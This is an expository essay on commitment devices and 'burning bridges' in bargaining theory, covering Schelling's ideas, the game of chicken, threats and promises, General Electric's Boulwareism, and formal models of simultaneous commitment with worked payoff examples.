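# Commitment devices and burning bridges as sources of bargaining leverage

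## What is a commitment in bargaining?

A commitment is a step, hard or impossible to undo, that fixes or narrows what someone will do later. A commitment device is what makes it binding, such as a contract, an agent with fixed instructions or a destroyed bridge. People often use such devices on themselves, as when a man who doubts he will keep to a diet bets a friend that he will, but in bargaining the aim is to influence someone else. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up some of his freedom, openly and for good, because the other side must then either accept his terms or bring about a result that is bad for both. The extreme case is commonly called "burning bridges", after the army that destroys its own line of retreat and so shows its enemy that it must stand and fight.

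### One sale

The sale of a house, the running example in Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000), illustrates the basic terms of bargaining theory. Aruna owns the house and would sell it for £50,000 or more. Mohan would pay up to £70,000. These are their reservation prices, the worst terms each would accept. The prices between them make up the bargaining range, where both are better off than with no sale. The £20,000 difference is the surplus, and the sale price determines how they divide it. At £55,000, Aruna gains £5,000 and Mohan gains £15,000; at £65,000, the shares are reversed.

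A reservation price depends partly on the outside option, which is what a party gets if it leaves the negotiation. In one variant of the example, a rise in the housing market would end the talks, but Aruna could then sell to another buyer at a profit of £3,000 and Mohan could find another house that left him £7,000 better off. Aruna will now accept no less than £53,000 from Mohan, and he will pay her no more than £63,000, which halves the range of prices both would accept. Muthoo distinguishes the outside option from the inside option, which is whatever a party enjoys during the talks, such as Aruna's use of the unsold house.

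None of this settles the price. Suppose the two agree on £60,000. Aruna would have taken £59,000 rather than lose the sale, and Mohan would have paid £61,000 rather than lose the house. If each knows the other's reservation price, each knows this as well. At any price in the range, at least one of them would have conceded more if pressed, and the other knows it. Even at £50,000, Aruna's minimum, Mohan would have paid more. "There is no resting place," Schelling wrote. One of them makes the last concession because they think the other won't, and the other holds out because they expect that concession.

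Economists have offered several ways of closing the gap. One is to consider how patient each side is. Muthoo expects a price near £60,000 if buyer and seller are equally impatient, and near £69,000 if Mohan is desperate for a house and Aruna is in no hurry. Incomplete information also matters. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on bargaining gives it as a leading explanation for strikes, lawsuits and wars, since a bargainer who does not know the other side's reservation price may make an offer that the other side cannot accept. Schelling's problem remains even when both sides know everything about each other, and he looked for the answer in how bargainers limit their own freedom to concede.

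### The game of chicken

Game theorists study the same difficulty in a game called chicken. Two drivers, A and B, head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can yield or refuse. Each wants the other to yield, and both do worst if neither does. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B yields | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A refuses** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

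An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains why equilibria matter: if everyone expected any other pattern of play, at least one player would do better by deviating, so the expectation could not last. In chicken, "both yield" is not an equilibrium, because either driver could refuse and get +1 instead of 0. Neither is "both refuse", because either driver could swerve and lose 1 instead of 10. The two outcomes in which exactly one driver yields are both equilibria. Each driver prefers a different one, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which will occur.

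In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. Let *p* be the chance that B refuses. If A yields, he gets 0 when B yields and −1 when B refuses, which averages −*p*. If A refuses, he gets +1 with probability 1 − *p* and −10 with probability *p*, which averages 1 − 11*p*. A is willing to choose at random only if the two averages are equal, which happens when *p* = 0.1. The same calculation applies to B, so each driver refuses 10% of the time, they crash 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and each gets an average payoff of −0.1.

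If A loses the ability to yield and B sees this, the top row of the table disappears. B must then choose between −1 and −10, so he takes −1 and A gets +1. A is no stronger, richer or braver than before, and he has one option fewer.

A gains from the commitment only if B sees it. If A locks himself into refusing and B doesn't notice, B still refuses 10% of the time. A then gets +1 90% of the time and −10 the other 10%, which averages −0.1, the same as without the lock. But the chance of a crash rises from 1% to 10%.

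Uncommitted players collide more often when the loss from a collision is small compared with the prize. Myerson analyses a game with the same structure in which two people may each claim an asset. A lone claimant gets its value *V*, anyone who defers gets nothing, and if both claim, they fight and each loses *c*. In the randomized equilibrium, each claims with probability *V*/(*V* + *c*). With his figures of *V* = 99 and *c* = 1, each claims 99% of the time and they fight in about 98% of encounters, so the expected gain for each is zero. If both people accept a custom about who owns what, one claims and the other defers, even though neither has made a commitment.

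### When is a threat credible?

A threat is a declared intention to harm the other side if it does not comply. Suppose A now chooses first and B watches him. B declares beforehand that if A refuses to yield, B will refuse too and they will crash. A refuses anyway. B must now choose between yielding, with a payoff of −1, and crashing, with a payoff of −10, so he yields despite his threat. A could foresee this, so the threat gave him no reason to yield.

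A threat or demand is credible when the other side has reason to believe that its maker will carry it out or hold to it. Schelling pointed out that a person who threatens mutual harm has no incentive to carry out the threat, either before the event or after. He does have an incentive to bind himself to carry it out, because a threat that works never has to be fulfilled. Myerson finds the same difficulty in promises. If a threat or a promise is useful only for its influence on the other player's choice, its maker has no general reason to honour it once that choice is made.

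A threat works if the other side believes it, even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the victim. The driver of a new car may threaten to smash into an old one, and a union may threaten a strike that would cost its members more than the employer. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa took roughly the view in 1957 that a threat convinces when it would hurt the victim more. Schelling (1960) rejected that view in *The Strategy of Conflict*. In the game above, B's threat fails because B would prefer to yield when the moment came. It would still fail if A lost 100 in a crash and B lost only 10.

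Something must therefore change B's later options or incentives. He can remove the option to yield, for instance by driving too fast to stop, or he can attach a penalty to yielding, for instance by arranging to look like a coward in public if he swerves. Schelling treated both as commitment, and regarded a perfectly firm commitment as the limiting case in which the penalty is so large that nobody would ever incur it.

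A penalty for yielding works as a commitment only if it is large enough. Suppose B forfeits 5 if he yields. He then loses 6 in total by yielding to a driver who refuses to, and 10 by crashing, so he still yields. A can work this out and refuses, which leaves B 5 worse off than he would have been without the penalty. A gives way only if the forfeit exceeds 9, because B then loses less by crashing than by yielding. Schelling worked through a larger game in which one player needed a penalty of more than 3 to make his threat persuasive and the other needed more than 4. If the only available penalty was between 3 and 4, only the first player could make a threat, and he had the advantage because the penalty was severe enough for him.

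Later theorists have built on the penalty version. Muthoo analyzes partial commitments, which a bargainer can revoke at a cost, and finds that bargaining power rises with that cost. In Dutta's (2023) *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, the ability to commit comes from the cost of conceding, which depends on what the players have demanded.

The choice between removing an option and penalizing it matters most when somebody has misjudged the stakes. If B must forfeit 12 for swerving, he will stay on course when he expects to lose 10 in a crash. If he learns at the last moment that he would lose 100, he will forfeit the 12 and swerve, and an opponent who has also learned this can count on him to swerve. A driver who is going too fast to stop will crash in either case, which makes his commitment more convincing but leaves him unable to correct a mistake.

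### Bluffs, warnings and promises

Negotiators say several other things that look like commitments, and the closest is the bluff. Mohan may tell Aruna that her house is worth only £58,000 to him, which is a lie about a fact. Even if she knows that he would pay £70,000, he can still announce that he is firmly resolved not to go above £55,000. Schelling doubted that "bluffing" describes this second case well. If Mohan's resolve rests on his confidence that Aruna will give in, and she does, it is hard to say whether he fooled her or told her the truth. Either way, nothing stops him from paying more if she holds out. To commit himself, he has to make his claim true, for example by placing a bet that he will lose if he pays more, because it is easier to prove something true than something false.

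A warning does not need a commitment device. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is describing what he would want to do anyway. If he says that he will shoot, he is probably describing something he would rather not do. Schelling proposed calling the first statement a warning and keeping the word "threat" for the second. A warning can also fail, because the speaker may have trouble proving what his incentives are, but a successful one spares both sides an outcome that neither wanted. To make a successful threat, the speaker first changes his own incentives or options and then reports the change, so the report is an accurate warning.

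Someone who makes a threat also differs from the driver who cannot stop because his commitment is conditional. The driver will do the same thing whatever the other driver does, but the person making a threat must remain able to act in two ways, depending on what the other side does or commits to. A threat therefore usually needs an accompanying promise. For example, a government that threatens to hunt spies without mercy gives them no reason to come forward unless it also promises immunity to those who do.

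A promise is a commitment that the other party wants and can enforce or release. A bargainer needs one whenever an agreement would leave him a reason to cheat. Schelling noted that law textbooks list "the right to be sued" among the privileges of a corporation. It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company that could not be taken to court. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve may want to free his prisoner, and the prisoner would swear never to identify him, but neither can make the oath binding, so the kidnapper may kill the prisoner instead.

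Sometimes the prospect of further dealings is enough to hold people to their word. In an example from Myerson, two players each get 30 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive, while a lone aggressor gets 50 and the other player gets nothing. If they play this game twice, a promise to be friendly in the second round if the other is friendly in the first is not credible, because aggression in the last round yields 20 more whatever the other does. Suppose instead that the second round is a different game, in which mutual friendliness gives each player 50, mutual aggression gives each 20, and each does best by matching what he expects the other to do. Mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both equilibria of this game, so the players can agree to be friendly in the second round if neither cheated in the first and aggressive if either did. Cheating in the first round then gains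 a player 20 but loses him 30 in the second. The promise and the threat behind it are both credible, even though neither player has given up an option or put up a forfeit.

### Where the idea came from

Schelling, best known as a theorist of nuclear deterrence, began with bargaining. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding text of game theory, but had not read the book itself. In 1948 he joined the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Western Europe, and worked in Denmark, Paris and Washington. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces his 1956 essay to the aid negotiations more than to the contest with the Soviet Union. The opponents Schelling had in mind were allies haggling over money. In a 1955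 book review, he had already noted that negotiators can be more effective when they lack flexibility. The standard result in economics at the time was that a bargain between a single buyer and a single seller has no determinate outcome. The mathematician John Nash had proposed a solution in 1950, but it left out the tactics of negotiation.

Schelling wrote the essay at Yale, where he had moved in 1953. He spent the summer of 1957 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked on American military strategy, and from then on he applied the idea to war and deterrence. *The Strategy of Conflict* reprinted the essay as its second chapter in 1960.

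Myerson ranks Schelling's book among the most important and influential in the history of social science. He first wrote this assessment for a conference in Schelling's honour, so some generosity is to be expected, but he supports it with evidence. Game theorists in the 1950s mostly studied what groups of players could secure by cooperating, and assumed that people could bind themselves to agreements. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten did much to turn the field towards players whose agreements nobody enforces. Both cited Schelling when their interests changed, Harsanyi in 1961 and Selten in 1964. In a joint 1988 book, they credited him as the first to point out how much depends on the ability to make firm commitments.

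Formal models of the bargaining tactic took longer to develop. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, quote a 1992 survey that found Schelling's view of bargaining as a struggle to establish commitments still largely unexplored mathematically. They add that this is no longer true. Some theorists now model the attempt to commit as an explicit move in the game, while others have players make ordinary offers while unsure what type of opponent they face.

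## How can giving up an option raise what one gets?

Schelling used a house sale in his 1956 essay to show how a bargainer can improve his terms by changing his own incentives. A buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to him. Announcing $16,000 as his limit would not bind him, so he has to make the limit true. One way is to lower the value of the house to himself. If he likes it because it is near his business, he could move the business so that the house was worth only $16,000 to him. But he would then be paying $16,000 for something worth $16,000 to him, which is no better than paying $20,000 at the start.

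Schelling's solution is for the buyer to make a recorded and enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At $16,000 he still gains $4,000. At $16,500 he would gain $3,500 on the house but forfeit $5,000, leaving him $1,500 worse off than if he bought nothing, and higher prices would be worse still. The bet lowers his reservation price from $20,000 to $16,000, although he values the house as much as before. It works better than moving the business because it costs him nothing at the price he wants and penalizes only higher prices.

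As in the game of chicken, the forfeit must be large enough. If the buyer pays a price *p* above $16,000 and forfeits *F*, his gain is 20,000 − *p* − *F*, which is positive only when *p* is below 20,000 − *F*. A forfeit of $3,000 therefore lowers his maximum only to $17,000, and a seller who works this out can hold out for nearly that much. The smallest forfeit that keeps him to $16,000 is $4,000, his entire gain at that price.

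| Forfeit for paying more than $16,000 | Most the buyer would pay | His gain at that price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $0 |
| $3,000 | $17,000 | $0 |
| $4,000 | $16,000 | $4,000 |
| $5,000 | $16,000 | $4,000 |

If the buyer pays the seller even a dollar more than $16,000, he also forfeits $3,000, which brings his total above $19,000. Without the forfeit, he might have paid less in total.

### What the bet needs

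The seller must now take $16,000 or lose the sale. If her reservation price is $14,000, she does better to take it, unless she is angry enough to keep the house out of spite. If it is $17,000, the buyer has made a mistake, because the bet rules out every price that would have suited them both, from $17,000 to $20,000.

The bet must also be hard for the buyer to get out of. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) that a commitment that is easy to reverse will not win large concessions. The seller must see the bet, just as the other driver in chicken must see the commitment, and she must understand how it changes the buyer's incentives. Schelling observed that a threat of mutual destruction cannot deter someone who is too unintelligent to understand it or too weak to control the people he represents.

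Finally, the buyer has to act before the seller does. Schelling imagined a society in which everyone regards the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If buyer and seller know each other's reservation prices, whoever first makes an offer with these words gets his price. The buyer therefore pays $16,000 unless the seller has already committed to $19,000. If they bargain by letter and an offer binds its writer as soon as he signs it, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale. Much of the later theory of bargaining deals with this danger of simultaneous commitment.

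If only some people consider the oath binding, and everyone knows who they are, those people have the advantage. When one of them says "$16,000, cross my heart," the offer is final, but anyone else who says "$19,000" is still open to bargaining.

Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to commit themselves. He concluded that bargaining was mostly an empirical subject, a matter of who can commit, how, and whether the other side will recognize the commitment. Usher (2008), in *Mysterious Bargaining*, comes to a similar view half a century later. He regards the indeterminacy of bargaining as the main idea of Schelling's essay and a neglected one. He argues that formal theory has not removed this indeterminacy, because most models get a definite answer by assuming a shared sense of fairness or a fixed procedure, and real negotiations are too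 different for that answer to apply.

### Ways to bind oneself

Schelling admitted that his bet was artificial and that a court might not enforce it. More practical devices take away the negotiator's power to concede, or leave him worse off if he does.

One way to give up an option is to send an agent with fixed instructions. A board of directors may authorize its agent to pay at most $16,000. If the board cannot meet again for several months, the seller gains nothing by persuading the agent, because only the board could raise the offer. American officials are in the same position in talks on tariffs or foreign aid when a law fixes their terms and Congress will not reconvene in time to change it. Without such a law, their foreign counterparts may believe that the United States would rather concede than end the talks.

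An agent may also have reasons of his own to stand firm. After a car accident, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can. It will have other accidents to settle, and if it backs down in this case, people will take its later threats less seriously.

Union officials can limit their own authority by stirring up their members. Suppose they want a wage of $2 and expect the employer to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade the members that the company could easily pay $2, and perhaps even that any negotiator who gets much less is incompetent. If the officials then accepted $1.60, they might lose control of the members or lose their jobs. The employer now faces a strike that the officials can no longer prevent. Schelling was cautious about motives, since an observer can seldom tell whether officials use the tactic deliberately, instinctively or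 by accident.

A negotiator can also announce his position so publicly that retreating would disgrace him. This requires an audience that will learn both his opening demand and the final result. A party with no public of its own may therefore try to keep the talks hidden from the other side's public, and two parties who both fear deadlock may agree to negotiate in secret. Governments make such announcements before international talks, and political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the penalty their leaders would suffer if they backed down.

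The American manufacturer General Electric bargained in this way for years. After a crippling strike in 1946 ended in a settlement that it regarded as a debacle, the company adopted a method that became known as Boulwareism, after the vice president who urged it. The company researched what its workers wanted, put together one "fair, firm offer", and advertised it to them through plant newspapers, letters, radio and television. It would correct the offer if the union pointed out facts it had missed, but not because the union disagreed. In 1960, according to the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit in *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company* (1969), the union's negotiators asked the company to delay its publicity so that its position would not freeze before they could suggest changes. The company publicized its offer the next day. A month later, with a strike approaching,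 the union proposed moving some of the offered money from wages to unemployment benefits, at no extra cost to the company. The company's chief negotiator replied that "we would look ridiculous to change it at this late date".

The strike began on October 2. Twenty days later the union gave in and signed a short agreement without having seen the full contract. General Electric got its terms, but publicity may not have been the main reason. Two years earlier the union had failed to raise enough support for a strike, and the company employed many managers and supervisors who could work through one. The company was also, in the court's words, "trapped by its own creation", because its commitment stopped it from considering a change that would have cost it nothing.

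The tactic also led the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that polices collective bargaining, to find that General Electric had failed to bargain in good faith. The court rejected the company's argument that the law barred the Board from considering its publicity. According to LexPlug's *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company*, a summary for law students, one judge wrote separately that the firm offer was lawful in itself, but that the company was wrong to advertise its refusal to bend. He objected that such publicity makes it almost impossible for a company to change position without damage to its pride and reputation, which is the effect Schelling described.

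Other negotiations can bind a negotiator in place of an audience. A union that deals with many employers can argue that a concession to one would weaken it with all the others. An employer with a single plant and a single union has no such argument, so the union has the advantage. The other negotiations may even be future ones with the same opponent. A government may resist a small local attack, even if it gains little by doing so, to make its next threat credible to the attacker. Myerson adds that an adversary can hold the government to such a policy only if the adversary understands the policy in detail and can judge whether the government has followed it. If the terms are vague, the government will be tempted to deny that they apply.

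A negotiator can also appeal to a principle. An employer is likely to doubt that a union will strike for $2.07½ and refuse $2.02¼, because one figure looks much like the next. A round number such as $2.00 is easier to defend, and so is an odd figure that follows from a principle, such as that wages must rise with the cost of living. If the union has upheld the same principle in the past, a concession now would discredit the principle as well as lower the wage, so the employer may believe that the union would rather accept deadlock than concede.

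### The last clear chance

Schelling called the common element in these tactics the "last clear chance," a term from the law of accidents. The legal term reflects the fact that two people heading for a collision may lose the power to prevent it at different moments. A bargainer who commits himself gives up his own power to avoid a bad result while the other side still has some. This works only if the other side knows it has the last chance and prefers giving way to the harm that would otherwise follow.

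Legislators gain leverage over the American president when they attach a provision to a bill at the end of a session. Once they have adjourned, they cannot offer him another version, so he must accept the provision or lose the bill. A government agency can put similar pressure on legislators by spending its annual budget early in the year. They must then vote more money or let its work stop. The economist Arthur Smithies called this tactic "coercive deficiency".

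A party can also get more because it lacks an option it never chose to give up. Schelling noted that a government that cannot collect taxes or control its balance of payments may receive aid that its allies would refuse if it could manage its own resources. The allies have the last chance to prevent a collapse that would hurt them too.

The tactic also suits someone who wants others to leave him alone. A man who visibly carries explosives that will go off if anyone attacks him may deter an attack better than a man who controls the detonator, because an attacker might expect the second man to lose his nerve. Similarly, a small force of troops with no means of escape, which strategists call a tripwire, commits its government to fight. Schelling borrowed a comparison from the journalist Walter Lippmann, who had likened this kind of protection to a jeweller's plate glass window, which anyone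 can break but not without causing an uproar.

Some threats leave the victim with the last chance to avoid the harm for a long time. A landlord who threatens to throw a tenant into the street must eventually carry out an ugly act or back down. If he shuts off the utilities instead, the pressure continues without any further decision from him, and the tenant decides each day whether to stay.

### Buying off the third party

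The seller of the house can counter the buyer's bet by offering the man who took it $100 to cancel it and telling him that if he refuses, she will sell for $16,000. At that price he collects nothing from the bet, so he does better to take the $100. Once he cancels the bet, the buyer's reservation price is $20,000 again.

This works because the forfeit is what Schelling called a transfer cost, not a real cost. If the buyer pays it, he loses $5,000 and the other man gains $5,000. The house is still worth $20,000 to the buyer, so a sale produces the same total gain for the three of them as before. If they can all talk to each other, they can cancel the penalty and divide that gain however they like. A contract therefore doesn't bind anyone if all its parties can renegotiate it, and the bargaining range is the same as it was before the bet.

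The bet binds the buyer only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or unwilling to deal. Releasing the buyer from the bet is worth at most $4,000 to the seller, the difference between $16,000 and the most the buyer would pay. If finding the third party and coming to terms with him would cost her more than that, she won't seek a release. The buyer can raise her costs by making bets with many people, each of whom she would have to find.

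In a footnote, Schelling imagined companies that specialized in refusing to renegotiate. A manufacturer with a single customer sells such a company a royalty on his output for a lump sum. The royalty is set so that he can afford to produce only at the price and quantity that give him the entire joint profit. The customer sees this and accepts the minimum share. The manufacturer pays his profit to the company in royalties but keeps the lump sum. The customer could threaten to make no deal. The company would then receive nothing, so it would seem to have every reason to give up its claim, but it could refuse if its business depended on a reputation for never renegotiating.

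Green (1992), in *Commitments with Third Parties*, analysed a principal who hires an agent under a contract that his opponent can see and that he cannot revoke. If all three can still talk afterwards, the principal never does better than he would alone. To gain anything, he must cut off communication between himself and the agent or between the agent and the opponent. Otherwise, a contract could help him only if he or his agent sometimes does worse under it as their share of the bargain grows. The buyer's bet has this property, because the man who took it collects only if the buyer pays too much. Green showed that an opponent can exploit such a contract by offering the agent a second one on top of it, which may leave the principal worse off than if he had hired nobody.

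Later work finds that commitments can survive the possibility of renegotiation. *Strategic Effects of Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (2012) finds that in some games, renegotiation leaves only outcomes that rest on threats the players would want to carry out anyway, but in a large class of other games, contracts with third parties still change the result. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) examines firms that use debt to commit themselves against a rival. Renegotiation may destroy the value of the commitment when the parties have the same information, but in general it does not when one of them knows more than the other. The house sale suggests why. If the man who took the bet does not know that his release is worth at most $4,000 to the seller, he may demand $5,000, and the bet stands.

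Even a third party who refuses every offer can only take the buyer to court, so the bet also depends on the judge enforcing it. Myerson objects that relying on the state to enforce contracts only moves the problem to officials, who must themselves be committed to punishing people who break contracts and leaving others alone. He answers that officials hold privileged positions and will lose them if they neglect their duties.

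### Getting out of reach or getting in first

Most other defences against a threat work only before the threatener has committed to it. Schelling remarked that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the threatener can no longer withdraw the threat.

A person who is out of reach before a threat is made may never receive it. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home, and a kidnapper cannot collect a ransom from a family he cannot contact. Schelling suggested that a law requiring the immediate confinement of a victim's friends and relatives could make kidnapping unprofitable, though he conceded it might be impractical. Diplomats can achieve something similar by limiting what they may discuss. If a delegation has authority to negotiate only tariffs on cheese and cars, the other side cannot easily extract a concession by threatening to raise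 a third tariff. Being out of reach also helps a bargainer who wants to make a commitment of his own. When bargainers commit themselves by sending binding letters, the one known to receive no mail has the advantage, because the other cannot deter him by letter.

In Schelling's view, the best defence against a threat is to carry out the act before the threat is made, since the threat can then no longer prevent it. When the act takes longer, a person can bind himself to it instead. In the 1950s, some police forces used numbered traffic tickets that could not be erased, so an officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver could no longer give in. Bank vaults with time locks protect staff in the same way, since a robber gains nothing by threatening a clerk who cannot open the door. But if the other side has already committed itself to carrying out its threat, binding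 oneself to the act makes the harm certain.

A person can also make himself immune to a threat, sometimes by worsening one of his own outcomes. Suppose North gets 3 if he goes ahead with a plan and East lets him, 2 if he drops it, and 1 if he goes ahead and East retaliates, which also hurts East. If East can commit himself to retaliate, North drops the plan and gets 2. But suppose North first arranges to forfeit 2 if he drops the plan. Dropping it is then worth 0, so he will go ahead even if East retaliates. East's threat could then only hurt them both, so he does not make it if he sees this in time. North gets 3 because he made giving in less attractive. The numbers are illustrative, but Schelling closed his essay with a game of this form.

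Insurance can have a similar effect by moving the harm to someone else. Schelling joked that the formal solution to right-of-way disputes was for one driver to become fully and visibly insured against every contingency. The other driver must then yield, and cannot copy him, because no company will insure the second driver once it knows the first is insured.

### Helping the other side to retreat

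Sometimes the other side has already committed itself, and neither side can accept what will follow. Both would then gain from undoing the commitment, but they may disagree on how, because different ways of undoing it lead to different terms. The committed side also has a reputation to protect, since its opponent will doubt its next commitment if it simply gives in.

A bargainer who wants to back out of a commitment needs an excuse, and his opponent may do well to supply one. If an employer has vowed to pay no more than "productivity" justifies, the union can show that productivity has several meanings, and that one of them allows a moderate raise. Schelling called this kind of argument casuistry. The union can also ask for fringe benefits in place of wages, so that nobody can easily compare the settlement with the employer's original figure. It must not celebrate, since the employer will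 not make a concession that everyone will read as surrender. Even if the employer doesn't want a way out, the union can weaken the vow by showing in advance that it is ambiguous.

An argument of this kind can fail, as it did for the people of Melos, an island that Athens wanted to subdue during the Peloponnesian War. In Myerson's reading of the Greek historian Thucydides, the two sides disagreed about Athens's reputation. The Melians, who were Dorians, argued that Athens was known for ruling the islands settled by another Greek people, the Ionians, so it could spare Melos without looking weak. The Athenians believed that their other subjects would think Athens was known for ruling every island in the Aegean, and would revolt if Melos escaped. They sent a costly expedition and destroyed Melos. The Melians' interpretation would have saved them only if the other islands had accepted it too.

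### Five features of commitment

In all of Schelling's examples of unions and governments, the bargainer has to make a commitment and convince the other side of it. Making the commitment is difficult, and neither side knows exactly how strong it is. For example, union officials who have stirred up their members may not know whether the members would strike over the last few cents.

Both sides may be able to use similar tactics, but seldom to the same degree. For instance, a democratic government and a totalitarian one may differ in how much public opinion can restrict their choices. Schelling did not say which of them had the advantage.

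The fifth feature is the risk that a bargainer will commit to a position the other side cannot accept, causing stalemate or breakdown. This risk also affects how the other side should behave. Schelling pointed out that the worst terms someone is free to accept, such as the minimum set by an agent's instructions, may still be much better for him than no agreement. His first concern may therefore be to stop his opponent from committing to something beyond that limit. If he can prove his limit, he may do better to start with a modest, truthful demand than an exaggerated one, because an opponent who catches him exaggerating may not believe him when he tells the truth.

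## What happens when both sides can bind themselves?

In Schelling's example, a buyer and seller bargain by letter, and their binding offers may cross in the post and prevent a sale that would have suited both. Schelling concluded that anyone about to sign must consider the chance that the other has already signed, or will sign before the first letter arrives. If commitments require a special ceremony, a bargainer may even gain by not understanding the other side's ceremonies, as long as the other side knows he doesn't. The other side then knows that only its own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

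Schelling did not calculate how often bargainers who see this danger would sign anyway. A small model suggests that they often would.

### A worked example

This model is a simplified illustration in the spirit of those by Vincent Crawford (1982) and by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008). Players A and B have 1 unit to divide. Before they talk, each simultaneously decides whether to try to commit himself to taking nearly all of it. An attempt holds with probability *q*. If it fails, the player is as free as if he had never tried. If neither player has a commitment that holds, they split the unit equally. If only one does, he gets nearly 1 and the other accepts the rest. If both do, they get nothing.

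Suppose both sides attempt to commit. A gets 1 if only his commitment holds, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*), and ½ if neither holds, which has probability (1 − *q*)². His average payoff is *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)²/2, which equals (1 − *q*²)/2. If A waits while B attempts, A gets ½ when B's attempt fails and almost nothing when it holds, for an average of (1 − *q*)/2. If A attempts while B waits, A averages *q* + (1 − *q*)/2, which equals (1 + *q*)/2. With *q* = 0.5, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

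| | B attempts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A attempts** | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| **A waits** | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Each side does better by attempting to commit, whatever the other does. Both therefore attempt it, and each gets 0.375 instead of the 0.5 each would get if both waited. Their commitments collide with probability *q*², or a quarter of the time, so a quarter of the surplus is lost on average. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike a driver in chicken, who yields if he expects the other to refuse, A attempts to commit even when he is sure that B will too, because B's commitment may fail.

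More reliable commitments make the loss larger. The players lose 1% of the surplus at *q* = 0.1 and 81% at *q* = 0.9. In the second case each gets 0.095, but A still won't wait, because waiting would give him only 0.05.

### What if committing is expensive?

Now suppose that an attempt costs *c*, whether or not it holds. Attempting gains A *q*/2 if B waits, but only *q*(1 − *q*)/2 if B attempts too. At *q* = 0.5, these gains are 0.25 and 0.125, and the outcome depends on where the cost falls:

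- If an attempt costs 0.1, both players still make one, and each ends up with 0.275.
- If it costs 0.2, each wants to attempt only if the other waits, so the game becomes a form of chicken. In the randomized equilibrium, each attempts 40% of the time, they fail to agree 4% of the time, and each gets 0.4.
- If it costs 0.3, nobody attempts and each gets 0.5.

Both players are therefore better off when the cost of commitment is high than when it is low. Of the three costs, 0.1 is the worst because it is too small to discourage either player from committing.

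When commitments never fail (*q* = 1) and attempting one costs 0.01, A has no reason to attempt if he expects B to, because they would certainly collide. In two of the equilibria, one player commits and takes nearly everything while the other waits. In the randomized equilibrium, each commits 98% of the time, they fail to agree 96% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0.01. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, found the same pattern in a more general model. When negotiators can bind themselves irrevocably at a low cost, the only symmetric equilibrium has a high probability of disagreement, and in the equilibria without randomization, one side gets all the surplus. This is true even though the negotiators know the size of the surplus, know each other to be rational and can make side payments.

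*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) draws on Ellingsen and Miettinen's work to explain why players who commit demand everything rather than a more modest share, such as 60%. Suppose the players split equally if neither commits. Committing to half or less then wastes money, because a player who stays flexible does at least as well for free. Anyone who commits will therefore demand more than half, so any two commitments will clash. Against a flexible opponent, committing to 60% earns 0.6, while committing to everything 60% of the time and staying flexible otherwise earns an average of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. Against a committed opponent, the demand for 60% earns nothing, and mixing in this way does no worse.

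### When backing down has a price

In the worked example, whether a commitment holds is purely a matter of chance. In Crawford's model, the first formal version of Schelling's idea, the players choose whether to keep their commitments, although chance still plays a part. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 12*, describes it as a two-stage game. Each player first demands a share. Each then privately learns how much he would lose by backing down, and chooses whether to do so. If the demands are incompatible and neither player backs down, there is no deal.

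A player in this model backs down only if the share the other player leaves him is worth more than the cost of backing down. Suppose A demands 0.7, which leaves B 0.3. B is sure to hold out if backing down would cost him more than 0.3, and at a lower cost he may still hold out in the hope that A will back down. If A demands 0.95, B is sure to hold out if backing down would cost him more than 0.05. A larger demand therefore makes the opponent more likely to hold out, an effect the worked example leaves out because it fixes *q* in advance.

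According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), Crawford showed that when backing down is unlikely to carry a high cost, every equilibrium includes some possibility of disagreement. The worked example suggests that this is because a player who makes an aggressive demand seldom meets an opponent who can't retreat, so he risks little by trying. The expected loss from disagreement is then small too. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur found that as both players' power to commit falls towards zero, every equilibrium approaches the generalized Nash bargaining solution, a compromise that maximizes a weighted product of the two players' gains.

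Bargainers who know the costs of retreat in advance can avoid disagreement altogether. Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, assumes they have this knowledge and models partial commitments, which a player can revoke at a cost. If the commitments are incompatible, the Nash solution determines the players' shares, taking the revocation costs into account. Under certain assumptions about those costs, the game has a single equilibrium, and a player's share rises with his own marginal cost, the added cost of conceding a little more.

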